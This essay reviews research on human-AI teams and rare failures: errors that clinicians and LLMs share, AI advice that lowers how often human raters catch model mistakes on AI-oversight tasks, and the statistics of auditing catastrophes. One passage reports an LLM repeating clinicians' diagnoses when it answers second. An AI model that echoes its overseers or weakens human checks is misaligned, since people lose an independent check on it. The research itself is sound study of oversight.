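People and modern AI systems probably fail in different ways. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, note that clinicians get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. LLMs invent facts, and their answers can change when the same clinical information comes in a different order. But LLMs learn from text that clinicians wrote, so they may pick up the same misleading habits. Some cases are also hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography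 study in which AI struggled with the lesions that radiologists found difficult.

The largest comparison is *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave five LLMs 2,133 written cases that physicians had diagnosed on an online platform without seeing the models' answers. Physicians and LLMs could each list several possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the correct one was on the list.

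Individual physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the LLMs did so in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. When an LLM missed the diagnosis, a physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, and when a physician missed it, an LLM listed it 31% to 51% of the time.

If the errors were independent, physicians would have caught 51% of the models' misses, the same share they diagnosed correctly across all cases. They caught fewer, so the errors overlap more than chance would predict. For the strongest model, the figures imply that the physician and the model both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their errors were independent. Even so, each could have corrected many of the other's mistakes. When Zöller and colleagues combined answers with a formula that gave more weight to better sources, adding one of the two best LLMs to a group of physicians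 helped more than adding another physician. Adding a single physician also improved the combined answer of all five LLMs, even though the LLMs together already did better than 85% of the physicians.

However, a formula combined these judgements, whereas a physician might be tired or defer to an LLM's confident answer. The results therefore show how much separate human and AI judgements could contribute, rather than how well a physician would do after reading an LLM's answer. The models are also old (the strongest were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). Newer ones miss fewer diagnoses, and it is an open question whether physicians would catch a similar share of the ones they still miss.

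### Fewer corrections from more accurate people

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how AI help changes this overlap. The researchers studied tasks that arise when people oversee AI systems, such as judging whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. They recruited 416 raters online, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. For each item, the researchers used the most common answer among three raters.

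Unaided raters were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 78.0% of the time. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person is therefore a more useful check on one of these models than the other model is, at least before the person has seen any advice.

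Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In *subtask delegation*, Gemini divided the task into parts, suggested answers to those it was confident about and left the others to the rater. Human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong when working alone.

The study does not report the share of items that Gemini and raters with this help both got wrong, but it can be calculated from the published figures. Gemini alone was wrong on about 36.6% of items. Unaided raters were also wrong on 63.8% of those items, or about 23% of all items. Raters with this help were wrong on 78.2% of them, or about 29% of all items. The other shares in this table are calculated the same way.

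| Share of all items | Unaided raters | Raters with subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| Only the model wrong | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Only the raters wrong | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| Both wrong | 23.4% | 28.6% |

The help roughly halved the mistakes that only people made and added about five points to the mistakes that people shared with the model. Average accuracy improved slightly, but people caught about 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes, which is a failure for anyone who employs them to catch those mistakes. Unaided raters judged 89.7% of unsafe plans for AI agents correctly, while raters with subtask delegation judged 84.9% correctly.

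The other kind of help had a similar effect. Sonnet offered up to three answers in random order, with a short argument for each. Human accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and overall accuracy also fell, to 61.7%. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time on a lie detection test and 16% on a test of emotional understanding. The researchers had hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the top answer was wrong.

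Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. They also compared raters with the answers each model gave when working alone, not with the advice it gave a particular rater, so the items that both got wrong are not exactly joint failures. For example, on two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping a rater, so they may have given bad advice on items they got right alone.

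The error rates are a poor guide to everyday oversight, because the researchers chose tasks on which models often fail. The fall in corrections is more informative, because it was large for both kinds of help and matches what happened to nurses and physicians who received misleading advice. Corrections probably fell partly because subtask delegation left people with little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

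AI help doesn't always increase the overlap in errors. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) compares two groups of physicians with an LLM on 40 cases. Before the physicians saw the LLM's output, both groups and the LLM mostly got the same four cases wrong. Afterwards, the number fell to three. But the LLM was right on 36 of the 40 cases, so the physicians had few mistakes to copy, and a change of one case could easily be due to chance.

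Shi and colleagues tested whether software could choose between a person's judgement and a model's, using 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two sources was more accurate, because neither people's confidence nor the models' was a good guide to who was right.

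### Evidence counted twice

People may also trust an AI too much because it agrees with them. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how valuable a second opinion can be. If one of them flags a patient and there is no second opinion, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

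But suppose that half of the AI's false alarms are for patients the doctor also wrongly flagged, perhaps because both react to the same harmless shadow on an X-ray. A patient flagged by both then has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. A doctor who assumes that their errors are independent will be highly confident in a diagnosis that is usually wrong. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*, and experiments have found it in financial and other decisions.

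Amin and colleagues turn the idea into a model in which a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small clues. The AI has its own set of clues, and λ is the share of them that the person already has. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, a person who neglects the overlap has an expected squared error of

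1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error if the two sets of clues were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. With τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1, a person working alone has an error of 0.5. Adding a weak AI with a precision of 0.25, two-thirds of whose clues the person already has, raises the error to 0.510. If the person allowed for the overlap correctly, the same advice would lower the error from 0.5 to 0.492.

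If less than half of the AI's information is redundant, its advice always helps in this model. If more than half is redundant, the advice helps only when the AI's precision, τ_A, is above (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.67 in the example. But once the AI's precision exceeds about 1.1, it does better alone than the person does with its advice.

This result is theoretical, without data, and concerns average error rather than the worst cases. It implies that a more accurate AI is not necessarily a better adviser. An AI trained to read an X-ray as a radiologist does could score well on a benchmark while giving the radiologist almost no new information. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss.

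### Who answers first

A person and an AI that would make different mistakes separately can still fail on the same case, because one of them usually sees the other's answer. Most research has looked at people who follow the AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence of the AI following the person. In some cases the AI gave its opinion before the clinician did, and in others it gave a second opinion afterwards. On average, the order seemed to matter little. Among the 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources.

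The AI's answers, though, differed greatly depending on whether it answered before or after the clinician. Amoei and colleagues describe a later analysis of 58 sampled cases from the trial. When the AI answered second, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in only 3%. An AI that has read the clinician's opinion is therefore probably a poor source of independent confirmation.

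The analysis was small, and the researchers did not plan it in advance. Repeating a clinician's diagnoses is not in itself an error, since many of them will be right and the AI could add others. But a clinician who sees their own diagnoses repeated may take that as support for them. Letting the AI answer first keeps its answer independent but makes the clinician's less so. Both answers stay independent only if the clinician and the AI each record one before seeing the other's, which takes more of the clinician's time.

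### An audit of paired errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that before a hospital adopts an LLM, it measure how often its clinicians and the model fail on the same cases. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without the model. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the clinician and the model were each right or wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the results are as follows.

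| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

In 8.0% of cases only the clinician is wrong, and the model might help correct the mistake. In another 6.0% only the model is wrong, and it might mislead a clinician who would have been right. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases. Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The actual rate is 2.1 times as high.

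The four cells can replace the assumption of independence in the earlier formula for a team's accuracy. Suppose again that clinicians accept 70% of right advice when they are wrong and 30% of wrong advice when they are right. The team then makes errors in 1.5% + 2.4% + 1.8% = 5.7% of cases, compared with 5.4% if we assume independence. The average is almost the same, although there are twice as many cases in which the clinician and the model are both wrong as there would be under independence.

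Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit in advance, for example that overlapping errors be at most 1.2 times as common as independence predicts. In their example, the limit would be about 0.86%, and the model would fail because the 95% confidence interval for the overlap runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Even a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of this size.

A limit based on this ratio can also penalise improvement. Suppose that a new version of the model is wrong in 2.2% of cases instead of 7.5%, and that overlapping errors fall from 1.5% to 1.2%. Patients are better off, but the overlap expected if errors were independent is now only 0.21%, so the ratio rises from 2.1 to 5.7. The correlation coefficient, on the other hand, can look reassuringly low when the ratio is high. In the original example it is only about 0.10, compared with the 0.41 that Shi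 and colleagues found, even though the ratio in their study was lower, at 1.7. A hospital would do better to set its limit on the share of cases that both the person and the model get wrong, and use the ratio and the correlation to understand why that share is high.

The share still treats all errors as equally bad. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm, because an overlapping error in an emergency matters more than one in an illness that would clear up without treatment. The hospital should therefore record how bad each of the 15 overlapping errors was. If all 15 were minor, the model might be safe to use despite failing the test, but if two were fatal, a ratio close to 1 would do little to show that it was safe.

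The audit cannot measure joint failures, because clinicians work without the model. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, which would show how many of the 8.0% the clinicians correct and how many of the 6.0% they copy. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published even the first stage for an LLM tested on the hospital's own cases.

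They also recommend sending every case where the clinician and the model disagree to a second clinician who has not seen it. In the example, this would mean reviewing at least 14% of cases, and would give the hospital a chance to correct every mistake that only the clinician or only the model had made. It would catch an error on a case both got wrong only if they had given different wrong answers. If they gave the same wrong diagnosis, there would be no disagreement to prompt a review.

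## How many cases does it take to measure a rare failure?

A trial can count only the errors that happen during it, and the worst errors are usually rare. If each case independently has probability p of a given failure, a trial of n cases has probability (1 − p)^n of containing none. Team B, in the running example, makes a catastrophic error in one decision in 1,000, so a 1,000-case trial has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing no catastrophic errors.

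In such a trial, the worst 1% of Team B's decisions are ten minor errors. Team B's estimated CVaR at 99% is then 1, the same as Team A's, instead of 100.9.

| Catastrophes in the trial | Probability | Estimated CVaR at 99% | Estimated mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1 | 0.04 |
| One | 37% | 100.9 | 1.04 |
| Two | 18% | 200.8 | 2.04 |
| Three or more | 8% | 300.7 or more | 3.04 or more |

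The last column shows that the severity-weighted average can miss Team B's catastrophes. Team A's mean loss is 0.06, so in 37% of trials Team B would have the lower average and wrongly appear safer.

### The rule of three

If a team has no failures in n cases, we can still put an upper bound on its failure rate, p. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^n, is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team with no catastrophes in 1,000 cases could still have a true rate of 3 in 1,000, three times Team B's.

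Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a catastrophe. A team's true rate has to be much lower than 1 in 1,000 for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is 1 in 2,000, it will get through 3,000 cases without a catastrophe only 22% of the time, and if its rate is 1 in 10,000, 74% of the time. A single catastrophe raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the researchers would need about 4,700 cases in total.

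Even a much larger trial without a failure may not be very reassuring if many people will use the system. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a hospital network that makes a million such decisions a year would have 300 catastrophes a year.

### The sampling error of CVaR

In a large sample, the standard error of CVaR (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is

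standard deviation of (L − VaR)+ / ((1 − α)√n)

*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that the CVaR estimate is approximately normally distributed. For Team B at 99%, VaR is 1, so (L − VaR)+ is 999 for a catastrophe and zero for every other case. Its standard deviation is 999 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 31.6. Dividing by the 1% tail probability and by √n gives a standard error of about 3,158/√n for the CVaR estimate. A trial needs about 98,000 cases to bring that standard error down to 10% of the true CVaR.

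A rough calculation supports this figure. A trial of 98,000 cases will contain about 98 catastrophes, and a count of independent rare events typically varies by about its square root, which here is about ten, or 10% of the count. Nearly all the uncertainty in Team B's CVaR comes from that count, so the CVaR also has a standard error of about 10%. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly plus or minus 20%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many cases, about 392,000.

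The severity-weighted mean depends on the same count. Estimating it with a 10% standard error takes about 93,000 cases, compared with only 2,400 for the error rate, which ignores severity. For a team like this, choosing the mean over CVaR therefore barely reduces the number of cases needed.

CVaR can be much harder to estimate than the mean when ordinary cases carry most of the information about the mean. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) shows why by taking any set of losses and adding 99 zero-loss cases for each real one. The mixture's CVaR at 99% equals the mean of the original losses. Since 1,000 mixed cases include only about ten real ones, estimating CVaR from them is about as hard as estimating an ordinary mean from ten cases.

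The standard-error formula can also be misleading on a small trial. With 1,000 cases, it gives Team B a standard error of about 100 and a confidence interval from −95 to 297, even though no loss is below zero. If the trial contains no catastrophe, no loss exceeds VaR, so the standard deviation calculated from the data is zero and the researchers would report a CVaR of exactly 1 with no sampling error.

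### What a maximum loss buys

A trial can't set an upper bound on CVaR unless there is a limit on how large a loss can be. A loss of a billion that occurs once in a million cases would add 100,000 to CVaR at 99%, but almost no trial would include one.

A severity scale with a maximum value solves this problem. Suppose the maximum is 1,000, and a 1,000-case trial contains no loss above 1. By the rule of three, at most 0.3% of cases have a larger loss. In the worst case under that bound, the worst 1% of cases consists of 0.3% with a loss of 1,000 and 0.7% with a loss of 1, so CVaR at 99% is at most about 301, which is a weak but valid bound.

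This calculation works because the scale has only a few levels, all fixed in advance. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) gives a bound for any losses with a known maximum. It uses a margin ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The bound is the CVaR recalculated as if a share ε of all cases had the maximum loss. If ε is larger than the tail's share of cases, the bound is the maximum loss.

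With 1,000 cases and δ at 5%, ε is 3.9%, so the bound for the worst 1% is 1,000 regardless of the trial's results. The data can't lower that bound until there are about 15,000 cases. With 98,000 cases and 98 catastrophes, the bound is about 490, whereas counting the catastrophes and putting an upper limit on their rate gives about 119. A guarantee that covers every possible distribution requires many cases, and a study with a short severity scale doesn't need one.

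Pariente and Indelman's more general result concerns estimating one system's CVaR from another that is easier to test, such as a simulation. If the two loss distributions differ by up to a share ε, the true CVaR can exceed the simulation's by almost ε/(1 − α) times the maximum loss. For example, a simulation of Team B might be perfect except that it replaces the team's catastrophes with minor errors. It would be wrong about only 0.1% of cases, yet its CVaR at 99% would be 1 instead of 100.9, the largest gap the result allows.

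### What heavy tails cost

Some losses, such as the money one bad approval could cost or the number of people it could harm, have no natural maximum. Their distribution may have a heavy tail, in which extreme values are rare but so large that they make up most of the total.

*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) shows that if the tail is light, halving the error in CVaR takes about four times as many cases, the same as for an ordinary mean. For heavy tails, the paper assumes only that the average of |L|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. Halving the error then takes 2^(p/(p−1)) times as many cases, which is eight times if p is 1.5 and 64 times if p is 1.2. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

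Prashanth and colleagues get these guarantees by leaving out losses above a limit that rises as the data accumulate. This stops one enormous loss from distorting a small sample. But the researcher must know in advance how heavy the tail could be, and the method discards the cases that a study of catastrophes is meant to find.

Heavy tails also make comparisons fragile. Mulumudi and colleagues construct an example in which one option truly has the lower CVaR, but adding or removing a single observation can reverse the estimated ranking. When p is 1.5, the chance of such a reversal falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many cases reduce it only about tenfold. The example is deliberately unfavourable, and real losses may behave better.

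Using the mean instead does not avoid this problem, since *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) points out that the strongest guarantees for the mean also assume a light tail. VaR is easier to estimate. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) notes that with heavy tails, the error in a high quantile is typically much smaller than the error in CVaR. (If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, CVaR doesn't exist.) But this precision is of little use in a study of worst cases. VaR at 99% does not reflect Team B's catastrophes, so it is 1 in practically every 1,000-case trial.

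### Comparing two teams

Most trials ask whether one team is better than another, which usually takes more cases than measuring either team to a similar standard. Suppose that AI help halves a catastrophe rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Researchers normally want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The standard formula for the number of cases per team is

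n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting the difference between these two rates takes about 47,000 cases per team.

| Difference to detect | Cases per team |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 94% or 96% | 1,900 |
| Catastrophes in 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 | 10,600 |
| Catastrophes in 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
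| Catastrophes in 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000 | 471,000 |

The first row compares Teams A and B on accuracy. A trial of that size would probably show that Team B is more accurate, but it would contain only about two of Team B's catastrophes on average, and there is a 15% chance that it would contain none. Even two catastrophes against none would be weak evidence of a difference. With groups of equal size, if one group has no failures, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant, because five failures would all fall in the same group by chance more than 5% of the time.

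### Many readings of few cases

These numbers assume that every decision is independent of the others. In practice a study often collects thousands of decisions from a few dozen people, or has many people judge the same cases. Decisions by one person tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. If each person makes m decisions and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, the effective sample size is

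n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 20 radiologists each read 500 images, for a total of 10,000 readings, and ρ is 0.01. The effective sample size is about 1,700.

For a rare failure, even a correlation of 0.01 implies large differences between people. If the average rate is 1 in 1,000, it could mean that one radiologist in 11 causes all the catastrophes, at a rate of 1.1%. A trial that recruits 20 radiologists at random would then have a 15% chance of recording no catastrophes, mostly because it might not include any of the radiologists who cause them. If all radiologists had the same rate, that chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

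Repeating the same cases does not make a test more likely to include a rare kind of case. In the study that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed, 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the computer's prompts, giving 9,000 readings in each condition. If one mammogram in 1,000 has some feature that misleads everybody, a random set of 180 has only a 16% chance of including one, however many readers interpret the set. Running a language model many times on each question in a small test has the same limitation.

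Dependence between cases that arrive close together is less of a problem, provided it fades quickly. Mulumudi and colleagues show that the error in CVaR then shrinks as if there were n/log n cases instead of n. Cases that share a reader or an image are a bigger problem because their resemblance doesn't fade. A reader's five-hundredth decision may be as similar to their first as their second was.

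### What pairing saves

Researchers can recover some of this lost precision by testing both arrangements on the same cases. Any difference in the teams' failure rates then comes only from cases where one team succeeds and the other fails.

The saving depends on how many new failures the AI causes while preventing others. Suppose again that it halves a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000. If it prevents half of the catastrophes and causes no new ones, the trial needs about 16,000 cases, each decided once with the AI and once without. That makes 32,000 decisions, compared with 94,000 in a trial with two separate groups. If, for every ten catastrophes that would occur without it, the AI prevents seven and causes two new ones, the trial needs about 28,000 cases. If the failures with and without the AI are unrelated, it needs 47,000 cases, which takes as many decisions as using separate groups.

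In the trials that tested wrong advice, the AI caused errors that people would not have made alone. A researcher who assumes that the AI only prevents failures may therefore plan a paired trial with too few cases, and will find this out only after collecting the data.

### The audit that almost nobody passes

Amoei and colleagues propose a paired audit for hospitals, in which the clinician and the model judge the same cases, but it still faces these limits. In their example, the two would both be wrong in 0.71% of cases if their errors were independent, and the whole confidence interval for the actual rate of shared errors has to be below about 0.86%.

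In 1,000 cases, a clinician and a model with independent errors would both be wrong about seven times. They would pass only if the audit found two or fewer such cases, which would happen 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time, and they would need about 31,000 for an 80% chance.

A failed audit of 1,000 cases is therefore weak evidence that the errors overlap too much. Amoei and colleagues take an interval that spans the limit to mean that the audit was too small, and advise the hospital to judge more cases or restrict how it uses the model. That is sensible, but most hospitals could not collect 20,000 cases with a reliable reference diagnosis. A looser limit would help more. If a hospital accepted up to twice the overlap expected from independent errors, the same pair would pass an audit of 1,000 cases about half the time.

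They also suggest a minimum audit size for measuring serious harm. If the harm occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases would find about ten instances on average. They describe this as enough to detect the problem but not to measure it precisely. That fits the 95% confidence interval for ten events in 1,000 cases, which runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

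The Swedish screening trial is about as large as trials of human-AI teams get, but it was still too small to settle its main question. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

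The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI was less than 20% worse. The upper end of the interval, 1.18, is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its own criterion. A 20% increase would have meant about 19 more of these cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for less work for radiologists is a value judgement.

Detecting a 12% fall in cancers between screenings with 80% power would take roughly 580,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as the trial had in each. At its actual size, the trial could reliably have detected only a fall of more than a third. This is because these cancers are rare, with only about 175 among about 106,000 women.

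The results for detected cancers were much clearer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. In the full trial, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29%. Detected cancers are three or four times as common as cancers that surface between screenings, and the difference between the groups was more than six times as large for detected cancers.

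More serious outcomes are rarer still. There were 75 invasive cancers between screenings with AI and 89 without. Excluding the subtype that usually has the best outlook, there were 43 cancers with AI and 59 without. Every count was lower with AI, which is encouraging, but the counts overlap, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. Gommers and colleagues present them as descriptive.

Using CVaR would not have given a more certain result, because it expresses the same uncertainty about the same 175 cancers in different units. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, CVaR at 99% was about 0.4 lower with AI. The standard-error formula gives a 95% interval from 1.3 lower to 0.5 higher.

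### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago. Civil aviation requires that certain catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement therefore isn't excessive, but it is difficult to show that software meets it.

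In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

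Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the need for long testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures and fixes was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. Testing finds the common faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them removes less risk. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. A hospital whose supplier regularly updates its AI has the same uncertainty about new faults after every update.

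Two mediocre systems that fail independently make an excellent pair, but Butler and Finelli show that testing for independence still requires measuring a very rare failure. In their example, three versions of a program run once a second and vote on the answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing the assumption means measuring how often two versions fail together, and that rate has to be as low as the one the engineers wanted to avoid measuring.

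It takes more cases to measure how often a person and an AI both miss a danger than to measure how often each one does. A few thousand dangerous cases are enough to estimate that each misses about 1%. But to show with 95% confidence that both miss no more than 3 in 10,000, researchers would need 10,000 dangerous cases without one shared miss. If the errors are independent, so that both miss 1 in 10,000 on average, there is only a 37% chance of seeing no shared miss in that many cases.

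Self-driving cars made this problem familiar outside engineering. Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so by the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries. They estimated that this would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, and that fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

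Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths. Seat belts and airbags would still protect people in a driverless car, and about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This assumes that the same share of crashes is fatal with and without a human driver. The equivalent for Teams A and B would be counting all errors instead of catastrophes, which would favour Team B.

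Most decisions that people make with AI don't need to meet aviation standards. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. The relevant comparison for a human-AI team is usually people working without AI. If unaided clinicians make a catastrophic error once in 1,000 cases, a large trial can show whether AI help makes a big difference, but no trial can show this if the rate is one in a million.

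### What prior evidence can add

Researchers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with new results. Suppose a team decided 2,000 cases at another hospital without a catastrophe, then another 1,000 in the trial, also without one. If the earlier cases are equally relevant, the team has 3,000 cases in total, and the upper bound on the catastrophe rate falls from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

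That condition is hard to meet. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can differ greatly between sites, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A hospital with older patients or more trusting clinicians might reasonably count those 2,000 cases as 500, or as none.

A trial with no failures supports only a modest prediction when there is no earlier evidence. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees 1,000 cases without a failure, should expect about a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also have none.

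A strong prior belief that a team is safe leads to higher confidence after a trial, but the trial may contribute little to it. A manager might think there is an even chance that a team never causes catastrophes, and that otherwise it causes one in every 1,000 cases. A thousand cases without a catastrophe are 2.7 times as likely if the team is safe, so they raise the manager's confidence from 50% to 73%. If the alternative is one in every 10,000 cases, the same result raises it only to 52.5%. With that alternative, a manager who began 99% sure would end up 99.1% sure. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers can demonstrate higher reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but not the highest levels.

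Very high confidence has to come mainly from knowing how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. That argument is much stronger than any number of tests in which a reactor did not explode. Engineers rarely understand a machine-learning system that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual tests from the outside provide very low confidence.

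They suggest surrounding the AI with simpler components that engineers can check thoroughly. For example, if an AI agent has no permission to delete a company's only copy of its records, a person can't cause that disaster by carelessly approving the agent's request. Establishing this doesn't require 3,000 cases without a failure, but someone has to anticipate the disaster.

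## Can unseen catastrophes be estimated from the failures already seen?

A trial too small to contain a catastrophe may still contain many lesser failures. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the largest losses in a sample to estimate how often even larger ones occur. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. If it worked for human-AI teams, a hospital could estimate its rate of disasters without waiting for them to happen.

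The method assumes that the worst losses are a continuation of the less severe ones. This is often reasonable for floods, because heavy rain causes both ordinary and extreme ones. The assumption is false for Team B, whose losses are either 1 or 1,000. A 1,000-case trial without a catastrophe would contain about 39 losses of 1, and nobody could calculate from them that a loss of 1,000 was possible.

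### The largest loss in each block

One way to study extremes is to divide the data into equal blocks, such as months, and keep only the largest loss from each. A study note from the Society of Actuaries calls these block maxima models. They rest on a result similar to the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent losses tends to follow a bell curve, for almost any distribution of the losses themselves. The equivalent for maxima is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. If the largest loss in a block, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the blocks get bigger, the chance that it is no greater than x must be

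exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter, ξ (xi), describes how quickly larger losses become rarer. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. If it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, and the frequency of large losses falls off roughly exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Essentially all the distributions in common use meet the theorem's condition for some value of ξ, according to *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021).

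The block maxima method wastes data because it keeps only the largest loss from each block. If a researcher divides 10,000 decisions into 100 blocks, only 100 losses remain, and a block with three terrible decisions counts the same as a block with one.

### Losses above a threshold

The alternative, called peaks over threshold, keeps every loss above some high value u. A second theorem, by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, concerns the excesses, meaning the amounts by which these losses exceed u. If u is high enough, the share of excesses greater than y is approximately

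(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. Its shape parameter ξ is the same as for block maxima, and its scale parameter σ reflects the typical size of the excesses.

If a share p of all cases exceeds u, multiplying p by this formula gives the share of all cases with a loss above u + y. Setting that share equal to 1 − α and solving for the loss gives

VaR = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/(1 − α))^ξ − 1]

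The excesses over VaR also follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the larger scale σ + ξ(VaR − u) if ξ is positive. The mean of such a distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

CVaR = VaR + [σ + ξ(VaR − u)] / (1 − ξ)

Suppose 5% of a team's decisions have a loss above 10 and σ is 5. The table below shows VaR and CVaR at 99.9% for different values of ξ.

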